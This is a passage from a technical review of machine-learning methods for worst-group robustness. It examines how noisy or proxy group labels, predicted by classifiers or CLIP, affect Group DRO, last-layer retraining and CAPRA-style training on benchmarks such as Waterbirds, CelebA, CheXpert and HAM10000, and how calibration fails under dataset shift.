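
In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested noisy labels in last-layer retraining, the approach DFR uses. They balanced the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones or giving more weight to the smaller ones. To simulate noise, they flipped each example's attribute label with probability $p$ and left its class label correct.

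With correct labels, balancing gives the minority half of the total weight. In the worked example, half would go to the proxy minority, 32% of which belongs to the real minority, and half to the proxy majority, 0.6% of which does. The real minority would therefore receive $0.5 \times 0.32 + 0.5 \times 0.006 \approx 16\%$ of the total weight. The researchers' formula gives the same figure for a 5% minority and 10% noise.

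They prove that WGA falls smoothly as $p$ rises, reaches ERM's level at 50%, where the labels are no better than random guesses, and never falls below that level. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear classifier, with every group spread symmetrically and equally widely around its own centre.

In the experiments, the damage from noisy attribute labels varies greatly between datasets. The table gives the worst-group accuracy (WGA) that Stromberg and colleagues measured when they balanced groups by discarding examples. The last two columns are for methods that don't use attribute labels in training, so the noise doesn't affect them.

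| Dataset | Groups balanced, no noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | Only classes balanced | RAD-UW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Coloured digits | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | 92.1% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 80.7% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 81.6% | 81.6% |

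On CelebA, balancing with attribute labels that had 20% noise still worked better than balancing without attribute labels. On MultiNLI, 10% noise removed nearly all the benefit. Noise made almost no difference on Waterbirds because the researchers retrained on half of the validation set, where backgrounds are already balanced, and randomly flipping labels in a balanced set leaves it roughly balanced. On CivilComments, balancing the classes already worked as well as balancing the groups, so the group labels added no benefit that noise could remove.

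RAD-UW, the researchers' own method, works like Just Train Twice but retrains only the last layer. Its first model is a linear classifier on the network's features with a strong $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds the absolute values of the parameters to the loss and so pushes most of them to zero. The penalty is meant to make the classifier use only the spurious features. On CelebA, replacing the $\ell_1$ penalty with an $\ell_2$ penalty lowered WGA from 83.5% to 68.4%.

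The paper recommends ignoring attribute labels if they might be noisy, and claims an advantage for RAD-UW from 5% noise on several datasets. On CelebA, however, RAD-UW beat only one of the two ways of balancing groups at 5% noise, and both at 10%. It also has more settings than the other methods, and the researchers chose them using correct group labels from the other half of the validation set. A developer with only noisy labels would have to use those instead. The researchers also flipped labels at random, whereas a real predictor is more likely to make mistakes on particular kinds of image.

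### Correct labels for the wrong attribute

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attribute can be the wrong one to choose even when the model performs unequally on it. The experiments were based on a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Other researchers had tried to close the gap by resampling men and women, without success. The model later turned out to be using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and men and women had these in different proportions. When test data were balanced for the devices, the model did equally well for both sexes.

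Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets, each with a class label and two attributes. The first attribute causes the failure, because it matches the class in 87.5% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. The second has no link to the class, but the spurious match is more common for one of its values (95%) than for the other (80%). A model that relies on the match will therefore do better on the value where the match is more common. The table shows the gap in ERM's accuracy between the two values of each attribute, in percentage points, on validation data with the same bias as the training data.

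| Dataset | Class | Attribute that causes the failure | Other attribute | Gap on causal attribute | Gap on other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Odd or even | Background colour | Digit colour | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | Pacemaker | Sex | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| CivilComments | Toxic | Mentions gender | Mentions religion | 1.6 | 9.5 |

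In all four datasets, the larger gap was on the attribute that didn't cause the failure, so a developer who chose the attribute with the larger gap would have chosen the wrong one.

The researchers trained 306 models with four methods. Two of these, Group DRO and resampling, change how much each group counts. The other two change the model itself:

- DomainInd gives each group its own output layer. For a new example, it uses the layer with the strongest response.
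- CFair trains the network so that its features look alike across groups within each class.

They tried 15 groupings with Group DRO and resampling, and 12 with the other two methods. The groupings included each attribute alone, attributes crossed with the class, finer splits, random groups, and groups with 1% to 50% of their labels wrong. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Compared with ERM, some groupings raised the AUC by more than 0.07 with Group DRO and resampling, and others lowered it by up to 0.08.

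When the data were grouped by the attribute that showed the disparity but didn't cause it, the AUC fell in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. The largest drop was 0.14, with CFair on MNIST. The paper reports no effect in four other combinations and doesn't describe the remaining two.

Grouping by that attribute didn't even close the accuracy gap between the attribute's own two values. The next table shows accuracy on the value where the model did worse, and the gap between the two, averaged over the four datasets and over Group DRO and resampling. The last column is a measure of remaining bias, which is explained below.

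| Groups used in training | Accuracy on worse value | Gap (points) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 | 0.527 |
| Other attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 | 0.527 |
| Other attribute × class | 69.9% | 7.4 | 0.527 |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 | 0.527 |
| Causal attribute | 69.6% | 7.4 | 0.527 |
| Causal attribute × class | 77.9% | 3.2 | 0.113 |
| Causal attribute × class, 50% noise | 74.1% | 5.6 | 0.118–0.189 |
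| Both attributes × class | 79.2% | 2.0 | 0.000 |

Grouping by the wrong attribute did about as badly as grouping at random. The harm on this measure was small compared with the variation between training runs, which was about 2.5 points. The wrong attribute therefore seems to have been mostly useless here rather than harmful, with a small loss in performance from using the method at all. The benefit of the right groups was much larger and clearer.

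The causal attribute also did not help these two methods until it was crossed with the class. Each of its values has the same share of matching examples, 87.5%, so rebalancing the values leaves the spurious correlation intact. CAPRA's uncrossed axes could have the same problem.

With noisy labels, performance declined once more than 10% were wrong, but Group DRO and resampling still beat ERM even at 50%. DomainInd and CFair were less robust to noise and often scored below ERM at every noise level. However, the paper's appendix describes the wrong labels as following the training set's own proportions, which keeps the small groups small. By that description, about 53% of each small group would still be correctly labelled at 50% noise. In the worked example at the start of this section, a predictor with an error rate of only 10% left 32%. The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor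 guide to how much of a small group is correctly labelled, which is what matters for that group.

### Measuring whether reweighting can remove the bias

Alloula and colleagues explain these results by how closely reweighting can bring the training data to the unbiased test data. The class and the two attributes form eight combinations, each of which makes up 12.5% of the test data. If $p_j$ is the share of combination $j$ in the reweighted training data, the figures in the last column of the table come from

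$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical. (The paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, but its main figures match this formula.) The eight combinations fall into four pairs with equal shares:

| Combination (two of each) | Test data | Training data | After balancing causal attribute × class |
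|---|---|---|---|
| Match, first value of other attribute | 12.5% | 23.75% | 13.6% |
| Mismatch, first value | 12.5% | 1.25% | 5.0% |
| Match, second value | 12.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| Mismatch, second value | 12.5% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Divergence | 0 | 0.527 | 0.113 |

Balancing the causal attribute and the class makes matches and mismatches equally common. It doesn't reach 0 because four-fifths of the mismatches have the second value of the other attribute, so the reweighted data contain too many examples with that value. Balancing all eight combinations of the two attributes and the class fixes this too, which may be why that grouping had the best results. Balancing the other attribute and the class changes nothing, since each of those four groups already makes up a quarter of the training data.

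The lowest divergence that a grouping could achieve correlated strongly with the AUC (coefficients of 0.73 to 0.97). But most groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between groupings that include the causal attribute crossed with the class and those that don't. The measure is also much less useful in practice than in the experiment, because calculating it requires a developer to know every attribute behind the bias and how common each combination is in training and will be in use, and to assume that nothing else will change. A developer who knew all this would hardly need the divergence to choose the groups.

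The pattern was less clear when the groups were used only to choose settings. On CheXpert, Just Train Twice reached an AUC of 0.791 with validation groups based on sex, the same as with pacemaker crossed with class. With all three labels crossed, it reached 0.682, below ERM's 0.740. The researchers had only 3,225 images for this dataset, so some validation groups must have been very small.

The study also covers only failures caused by spurious correlations. If a disease looked different in men and women, or if the training data contained very few women, grouping by sex might well be the right choice.

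Some groups don't allow reweighting to remove a bias even though they are related to it. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, call these imperfect partitions and give an example with two equally large groups. A spurious feature and the class can each be 0 or 1:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of class 0 when the feature is 0 | 50% | 100% |
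| Share of class 0 when the feature is 1 | 0% | 50% |

To stop a model from linking feature 1 with class 1, training should put more weight on examples of class 0 with feature 1. These are all in group 2, but so are many examples of class 0 with feature 0, which strengthen the link between feature 0 and class 0. If group 2 has weight $w$ and both feature values are equally common in each group, the share of class 0 is $0.5 + 0.5w$ when the feature is 0 and $0.5w$ when it is 1. The difference is 50 percentage points for any $w$, so Group DRO can't remove the correlation.

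Zhou and colleagues' solution, group-conditional DRO, also reweights examples within each group according to their losses. They report that it clearly beat ERM and Group DRO on three tasks under various groupings, but it probably brings back some of CVaR DRO's sensitivity to wrong class labels. Alloula and colleagues consider the groups in the 2021 paper somewhat unrealistic. Even so, the example shows that a grouping can separate the data by something relevant and still be useless for reweighting.

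### What an audit on proxy groups can guarantee

A developer may also use proxy groups only to check a finished model. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove a limit on how much such a check can miss. They use a criterion called multiaccuracy, under which a model's predicted probabilities should be correct on average in every group. The violation for group $g$ is

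$$\text{AE}(f, g) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[g \cdot (f(X) - Y)]\,\big|$$

where $f(X)$ is the predicted probability, $Y$ is 1 or 0, and $g$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Since non-members count as 0, this equals the average bias within the group multiplied by the group's share of the population. A stricter criterion, multicalibration, makes the same comparison separately at each level of predicted probability.

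For both criteria, the violation on the true group exceeds the violation on its proxy $\hat{g}$ by at most

$$F = \min\left(\text{err}(\hat{g}),\ \sqrt{\text{MSE}(f) \cdot \text{err}(\hat{g})}\right)$$

where $\text{err}(\hat{g})$ is the share of all people whom the proxy assigns wrongly and $\text{MSE}(f)$ is the model's mean squared error. The developer can calculate this without knowing anyone's true group, as long as somebody has measured the proxy's error rate on similar people.

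As an invented example, suppose the model's mean squared error is 0.04 and the proxy is wrong for 10% of people, as in the dilution example. Then $F = \sqrt{0.04 \times 0.10} \approx 0.063$. If the model had no violation on the proxy group, its average bias on a true group containing half the population could be at most $0.063 / 0.5 \approx 0.13$, which is a useful guarantee. For a group containing 5% of the population, the limit would be $0.063 / 0.05 \approx 1.26$. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound gives no information about that group.

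A proxy's overall error rate is a poor measure of its quality for a small group. A predictor that assigned nobody to the 5% minority would be wrong for only 5% of people and would give a lower $F$ of 0.045. To guarantee an average bias of at most 0.1 for this minority, the proxy would have to be wrong for no more than 0.5% of people, even if the check on the proxy group found no violation.

Bharti and colleagues tested the bound on 127,118 chest X-rays from CheXpert, with a model that detects pleural effusion. They predicted sex and race from the images and combined the predictions into 14 groups. The proxy for women was wrong for 2.7% of patients, the proxy for white patients for 9.2%, and the proxy for Black women for 2.0%. For a decision tree, the bound on the worst multicalibration violation was 0.42. Correcting the tree's predictions on the proxy groups lowered the bound to 0.13.

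This improves the guarantee substantially, but the figures are again weighted by group size. A bound of 0.13 allows an average bias of 0.26 in a group containing half the patients, and gives no information about a group containing less than 13% of them. Smaller groups can have tighter bounds. For Black women, proxy errors add at most 0.02, but if they made up 3% of patients, that would still allow an average bias of 0.67.

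Correcting a model on proxy groups also has a limit. Two better models, a logistic regression and a neural network trained directly on the images, had bounds of 0.11 and 0.12. Their violations on the proxy groups were already small, at about 0.03, and further correction made almost no difference. Most of the remaining bound came from errors in the proxies, so lowering it much more would require better proxies or a more accurate model.

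## What happens when models are trained on proxy groups

Impure proxy groups can still work for training if the best solution for the true groups needs only moderate extra weight on the minority. Experiments are needed to determine whether they work with real predictors and datasets, but few researchers have made all the necessary comparisons.

### What a fair test compares

Anyone who wants to show that proxy groups can replace real group labels needs to compare a model trained on the proxy groups with three others:

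- A model trained with ERM shows whether group-robust training achieved anything.
- A model from a label-free method, such as Just Train Twice or class balancing, shows whether predicting the groups was worth the effort.
- A model trained on the true groups with the same method shows how much the prediction errors cost.

All four models need to be evaluated on the true groups, because the predictor's errors affect scores on proxy groups. In the dilution example, the gap measured between proxy groups was less than a third of the gap between the true groups.

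A simple summary is the share of the gap between ERM and true-group training that the proxy groups close:

$$R = \frac{\text{WGA}_{\text{proxy}} - \text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}{\text{WGA}_{\text{true}} - \text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}$$

A high $R$ can mislead unless it is compared with the result of a method that needs no group labels. When Yang and colleagues tested Concept DRO on Waterbirds, it closed 96% of the gap ($R$ = 96%), but Just Train Twice closed 78% of the same gap without predicting any named attribute.

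For a fair comparison, the models also need the same network, the same amount of tuning and the same validation labels. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, report a WGA of 7.9% for ERM on Waterbirds, while Tsirigotis and colleagues list 86.7% with a different network and different tuning. Papers still often compare against borrowed baselines. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes its Group DRO figures for all five datasets from earlier papers, so a difference of a point or two from those figures could easily come from the training setup.

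### Waterbirds, CelebA and the older benchmarks

PG-DRO and Concept DRO are early methods for which all three comparisons are available. PG-DRO predicts the attribute using a labelled validation set, while Concept DRO defines it with example images. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the true groups. The models trained on the true groups use ordinary Group DRO.

| Method and dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Proxy groups | True groups |
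|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-DRO, Waterbirds | 63.2% | 86.7% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| PG-DRO, CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 90.0% | 88.7% |
| PG-DRO, MultiNLI | 66.4% | 72.6% | 78.9% | 77.5% |
| PG-DRO, CivilComments | 58.4% | 69.3% | 73.6% | 69.1% |
| Concept DRO, Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.8% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Concept DRO, CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Concept DRO, coloured digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 69.3% | 74.7% |

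PG-DRO appears to do better with predicted groups than Group DRO does with the true ones, but on Waterbirds and CelebA the lead is no larger than the variation between training runs. Ghosal and Li attribute the lead to soft group membership. They also ran ordinary Group DRO on hard predicted labels, which gives a cleaner measure of how much prediction errors lower accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds, 2.7 points below the result with true groups, and 88.6% on CelebA, almost the same as with true groups. PG-DRO's 4.5-point lead on CivilComments is larger than the variation between runs, but there is no hard-label result for that dataset, so differences in tuning could also explain the lead.

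More surprisingly, PG-DRO still reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA with group labels on only 5% of the validation set, while Just Train Twice reached 76.0% and 82.2% with the same labels. With so few labels, only about 35% of the predicted waterbird-on-land group would actually be waterbirds on land, but that is still seven times the share of land backgrounds among all waterbirds. That seems to be enough on Waterbirds, where the network can already recognise the birds and mainly has to stop relying on the background.

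When CLIP supplied the group labels instead, PG-DRO reached 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. Ghosal and Li describe this version as free of group annotation. But they chose their models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and give no other rule for this version, so true validation group labels probably still helped choose the settings.

Concept DRO was tested more strictly because Yang and colleagues also used the inferred groups to choose its settings. It came within about a point of true-group training on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also tried the inferred groups in Correct-n-Contrast, a method that trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class with different attributes. Replacing the true labels with inferred ones lowered WGA from 88.7% to 86.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.4% to 87.2% on CelebA. Prediction errors therefore did little harm with either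 training method.

On coloured digits, Concept DRO did worse than Just Train Twice and the clustering method GEORGE, which reached 76.4%. GEORGE reached a similar 76.2% on Waterbirds but only 54.9% on CelebA. Naming the attribute was apparently most useful where the images didn't fall into obvious clusters. Concept DRO also needed a good description of the attribute. Generic prompts for the example images lowered its WGA on CelebA from 87.9% to 75.6%, still far above ERM, but pushed it below ERM on Waterbirds. The number of images mattered less, since Concept DRO beat GEORGE on both datasets with only four.

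These benchmarks test prediction errors but not the choice of attribute, because the researchers already knew that background and gender were the spurious features. A hospital usually doesn't know which features are spurious. Methods without named attributes have also caught up on the same datasets. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA using groups inferred without annotations. It uses a different network, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but beating Just Train Twice is no longer a demanding test.

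### Newer sources of group labels

Vision-language models such as CLIP have made it easier to label a named attribute. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses CLIP to label the attribute, then reweights training by those labels. With one version of CLIP, label accuracy in the worst-labeled group ranged from 72.0% to 97.1% across datasets, so a developer can't assume that the same model will label every attribute equally well.

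Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses CLIP without naming the attribute. It works on the features of a frozen CLIP network:

1. Remove from each image's features the directions that correspond to the class names, such as "waterbird" and "landbird".
2. Train a classifier on what remains. With much of the class information gone, it has to rely more on features such as the background.
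3. Mark each training image as right or wrong under this classifier, and cross the result with the class label to get the groups.
4. Train a new classifier to predict these groups, with a correction for how common each group is, then add up the parts for each class.

The images the first classifier gets wrong play the same role as the error set in Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, these images included 80.4% of the worst group, compared with 78.6% for the Just Train Twice error set, and 44.3% of them were from that group, compared with 24.1% of the Just Train Twice set.

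Zhu and colleagues then ran their training method with the true groups, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons available. The third dataset, MetaShift, contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| PPA without step 1 | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| PPA | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
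| PPA's training method with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 75.1% | 84.1% | 83.2% |

With the training method held fixed, true groups beat inferred groups on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Inferred groups look 7 to 9 points better when compared only with the true-group result in the last row, but that advantage comes from PPA's training method. The choice of network also matters. With a larger CLIP model on Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 90.8% and PPA 87.2%. Zhu and colleagues also used validation WGA to choose their models for these three datasets, so group labels still played a part.

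True labels don't guarantee success either, so proxy groups can match their results and still leave a model inaccurate on minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares Group DRO on true labels with Group DRO on labels from SpRAy, which clusters heat maps of influential pixels. On the Squares dataset, SpRAy's labels were almost perfectly accurate, and the paper attributes the small differences in results to chance. But in one version of Squares, Group DRO misclassified about half of the minority examples, compared with nearly all of them for ERM.

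*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (September 2026) extends PG-DRO by adjusting the group predictor according to how well the final model does on validation data, rather than aiming to predict the groups accurately. It argues that the predictor does not need high accuracy. This makes sense for training, where a group is useful if it leads to the right weights. But the resulting groups may no longer correspond to the named attribute, so they would be a poor basis for an audit.

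### CAPRA with five training methods

Medical images are a harder case because the cause of failure is usually unknown. Li and colleagues tested whether CAPRA's calibrated predictions of attributes such as age and image quality improve five existing training methods. Group DRO, Just Train Twice and DFR are three of them. The other two are:

- **DPE (Diverse Prototypical Ensembles).** A prototype classifier stores a typical feature vector for each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest one. DPE combines several of these classifiers and encourages them to differ, without using group labels. If a skin disease has two visually distinct forms, a single prototype might fall between them and match neither, while two members of the ensemble could each learn one form.
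- **GSR (Group-robust Sample Reweighting).** This method retrains the last layer and weights the training examples with influence functions, which estimate how much each example affects the model's errors. It needs a limited number of group labels.

The tasks were to grade diabetic retinopathy on BRSET, distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion on HAM10000 and detect pleural effusion on CheXpert. Each WGA cell gives the result without CAPRA and then with it. The last column gives the change in balanced accuracy (BA), in points, for each dataset in the same order.

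| Method | WGA, BRSET | WGA, HAM10000 | WGA, CheXpert | Change in BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 51.5% → 69.9% | 20.5% → 33.2% | 48.1% → 61.4% | +20.5, +39.1, +16.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.3% → 73.2% | 27.6% → 41.0% | 61.5% → 66.9% | +4.7, +13.4, −2.4 |
| DFR | 65.7% → 70.4% | 26.8% → 28.0% | 77.7% → 74.5% | +1.4, +0.3, −8.5 |
| DPE | 66.9% → 79.0% | 39.1% → 49.4% | 69.6% → 71.5% | +1.4, +2.6, +1.2 |
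| GSR | 61.0% → 64.4% | 34.1% → 41.1% | 66.2% → 68.3% | −4.3, −0.3, +1.6 |

WGA rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons and balanced accuracy in 11. The average gain in WGA was about 10 points on BRSET, 9 on HAM10000 and 4 on CheXpert. The reported uncertainty ranges overlapped in four of the 14 cases where WGA rose. The 15 results aren't independent, since the methods share datasets and attribute predictors.

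The exception is DFR on CheXpert, where CAPRA lowered both measures. Without CAPRA, DFR had the best WGA and balanced accuracy of any method on that dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that DFR had already captured most of the relevant group structure.

The gains on HAM10000 are large, but even the best model in the comparison, DPE with CAPRA, misclassified just over half of the cases in its worst group. The measure excludes groups with very few examples, so some patients in those groups may get worse results than the table shows.

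Li and colleagues also ran an ablation, which adds or removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. They started with a version based on images alone, then added CAPRA's interface (its predicted attributes and the associated probabilities and weights), and then what the paper calls calibrated priors.

| Dataset and method | Measure | Images alone | With CAPRA's interface | With calibrated priors |
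|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRSET, Just Train Twice | WGA | 58.9% | 70.8% | 73.6% |
| | BA | 63.7% | 73.9% | 75.2% |
| BRSET, DPE | WGA | 65.1% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| | BA | 72.4% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| HAM10000, Just Train Twice | WGA | 27.6% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| | BA | 54.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| HAM10000, DPE | WGA | 39.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% |
| | BA | 70.8% | 74.5% | 76.2% |

Calibration made the clearest difference for Just Train Twice on HAM10000, where it raised WGA by 13.2 points to 54.2%, but balanced accuracy by only 0.7 points. This is the paper's best sign that better group information can help the worst group specifically, not just the model in general. The 54.2% is also higher than the 49.4% in the main comparison. In the other three cases, calibration raised WGA by 1.7 to 3.2 points, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

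The size of the gains depends on the starting point. For DPE on BRSET, balanced accuracy started at 72.4% in the ablation's images-alone version and rose by a total of 8.9 points. In the main comparison, it started at 84.6% without CAPRA and rose by only 1.4 points.

### What CAPRA's gains can be credited to

Li and colleagues keep the true metadata for calibration and auditing, so their WGA appears to be measured on recorded groups, as a fair test requires. But the comparison includes no ERM model and no model trained on true groups, and even the Group DRO baseline used groups discovered without metadata. The results can show that CAPRA's groups are better than those discovered groups, but we can't calculate $R$ or tell how much better recorded labels would have been.

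The weak baseline also makes Group DRO's improvement look more impressive. Group DRO's balanced accuracy on HAM10000 rose from 33.8% to 72.9% with CAPRA, but DPE reached 71.9% without it. On CheXpert, Group DRO with CAPRA had a WGA of 61.4%, almost the same as Just Train Twice alone and 16 points below DFR alone. CAPRA may have helped Group DRO mainly because the groups it used before were bad.

The 39-point gain in balanced accuracy can't be credited to grouping alone, though this is an inference from CAPRA's design and not a finding of the paper. New groups affect Group DRO only by changing the weights of the training examples. CAPRA's interface also includes text tags with the predicted attributes, which the diagnostic model can use as input. A predicted age or lesion location could make diagnosis easier for every patient, whatever the weights. The tags come from the same image, but the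 attribute predictors may have learned from labelled data that the baseline never received.

Other results fit this explanation. On all three datasets, Group DRO gained more in balanced accuracy, which averages over all classes, than in WGA. Li and colleagues also tested the complete CAPRA method on BRSET, where its WGA was 71.1%, compared with 72.9% for a simpler version, apparently without the extra weighting. The difference is within the reported uncertainty, but there is no sign that the weighting helped on those data.

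Three additional experiments would separate the explanations. ERM with the predicted attributes as input would isolate the effect of those attributes, and group DRO on CAPRA's groups with only images as input would isolate the effect of the groups. Training the same image-only model on recorded groups would then show how much prediction errors hurt performance. A class-balanced model would also be a useful control because it needs no group labels.

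### Training on a discovered subgroup

Bissoto and colleagues tried training on a group that nobody had named in advance. They clustered chest X-rays using CLIP features and a cardiomegaly model's predictions, which produced 15 subgroups. The model's accuracy on these ranged from about 0.61 to 0.92. The subgroup with the lowest accuracy, A5, consists mostly of images that the model classified as positive (sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.02), so it reflects a pattern in the model's predictions more than a recognisable kind of patient.

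The researchers looked through the images in the second-worst subgroup, A10, whose accuracy was 0.76. They repeatedly found pacemakers and suspected that the model was relying on them. A separate clustering with features from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, also produced a low-accuracy subgroup associated with pacemakers, which makes it less likely that the link was an accident of one set of features.

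They then trained a new model with Group DRO, using membership in the discovered subgroup, A10, as the group label. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The researchers used no other group labels for training or tuning and kept the pacemaker annotations for the final test, so a hospital without pacemaker labels could have trained the model in the same way.

But those annotations covered only 200 test images, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the gain. Even if all 200 patients had pacemakers and half had enlarged hearts, a 3.2-point gain would amount to about six images. If enlarged hearts were as common as in the whole test set, about 15%, there would be 30, and detecting two more would produce the gain. The result is a proof of concept, as the researchers describe it.

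The experiment also didn't include a model trained on true pacemaker labels or one trained with a label-free method. A10 didn't contain all the pacemaker images, and its images differed from the rest in other ways, including the direction of the X-ray beam. The groups don't seem to have been split by diagnosis, which Alloula and colleagues found necessary for Group DRO to remove a spurious correlation. The model may therefore have improved for some reason other than relying less on pacemakers.

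The same paper includes a dataset that would have allowed a complete test. The researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and made both more common in positive images. Clustering separated all four combinations of the marks, so the researchers could have compared training on the discovered groups with training on the known true groups. They used this dataset only to check the clustering and report no retraining on it.

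## Whether proxy groups survive dataset shift

Most of the gains in the previous section came from models trained and tested on data from the same source. A hospital that adopts such a model has different patients and equipment, so it faces dataset shift, meaning any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Proxy groups make the shift harder to handle because the attribute predictor also has to work on the new images.

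### What can change at a new hospital

Three things can change, separately or together:

- The groups' proportions can change. A clinic for older people sees more patients over 80 than the hospital that supplied the training data, even if its 80-year-olds have similar X-rays.
- The members of a group can change. Patients over 80 may be sicker at the new hospital, or a different scanner may alter how their images look.
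- The attribute predictor's accuracy can change. A model that estimates age from clinic photographs may make more mistakes on handheld ones.

Group DRO is designed only for shifts in the proportions of groups. Changes within a group can hurt its performance even when every group label is correct. The group predictor's accuracy matters only when its predictions replace the labels.

Proxy groups also weaken the protection against changed proportions, because the protection then covers only mixtures of the proxy groups. In the earlier dilution example, the real minority made up 32% of the proxy minority and 0.6% of the proxy majority, so its share of any mixture of the two is between 0.6% and 32%. A new hospital where half the patients belonged to the minority would be outside that range. Model A's average loss there would be 0.5, although its highest loss on the proxy groups was 0.36.

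PG-DRO and Concept DRO use predicted attributes only to train the model, so a hospital can make diagnoses without running the attribute predictor. It would still need the predictor to audit the model on patients without recorded attributes. CAPRA's diagnostic model, however, also receives the predicted attributes as text tags, so a wrong tag could directly affect a diagnosis.

### Why calibration doesn't carry over

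A predictor can become miscalibrated at a new hospital without making any more mistakes on either group. Suppose it keeps its 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity while the minority's share of patients changes:

| Minority's share of patients | Chance that a positive prediction is right | Chance that a negative prediction misses a minority patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
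| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

If developers calibrate the predictor where the minority is 5% of patients, a positive prediction there correctly implies a 32% probability that the patient belongs to the minority. At a hospital where the minority is 20% of patients, the correct probability is 69%.

If only the proportions have changed, the correction is simple. With $\pi$ for the minority's share and $q$ for the predicted probability,

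$$\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{new}}} = \frac{q_{\text{old}}}{1-q_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Going from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds by 4.75, which turns 32% into 69%. The hospital can even estimate the new share without any group labels. If a fraction $r$ of its patients get a positive prediction, then

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{r - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

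With 26% positive predictions, this gives $(0.26 - 0.10)/0.80 = 20\%$.

But the formula assumes that the predictor is as accurate as before. If the minority is still 5% of patients but a new camera has lowered specificity to 80%, positive predictions rise to 23.5%, and the formula wrongly puts the minority's share at 17%. The hospital would then recalibrate the probability for a positive prediction from 32% to 65%, moving it further from the true figure of 19%.

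To tell a change in patients from a change in accuracy, the hospital needs recorded attributes for some of its own patients. A random sample of 500 would include about 25 members of a 5% minority. That is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 12 percentage points, and specificity within about three. The hospital would have to repeat the check after any major change in equipment.

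CAPRA has this problem too, because Li and colleagues fit the temperature and the confusion matrix on data from the original source. The correct values in the matrix change with the groups' proportions, as do the percentages in the table above. This change doesn't affect the training weights, since training happens at the source, but it could mislead a hospital that uses the calibrated probabilities to audit its own patients.

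Researchers have more evidence on how diagnostic models perform at new sites than on how attribute predictors do. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports losses of up to 24% in specificity on external data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. If attribute predictors also lose specificity but keep their sensitivity, a small group would be harmed more than if the reverse happened, as the dilution example showed.

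### When the members of a group change

Jo and colleagues tested what happens when a rare group looks different in use. They altered three standard benchmarks and kept the group labels:

- In the coloured digits, they rotated the rarest group's test images by 90 degrees.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in the training images and all seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans, in the test images.
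- In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training images wore glasses, and all of those in the test images did.

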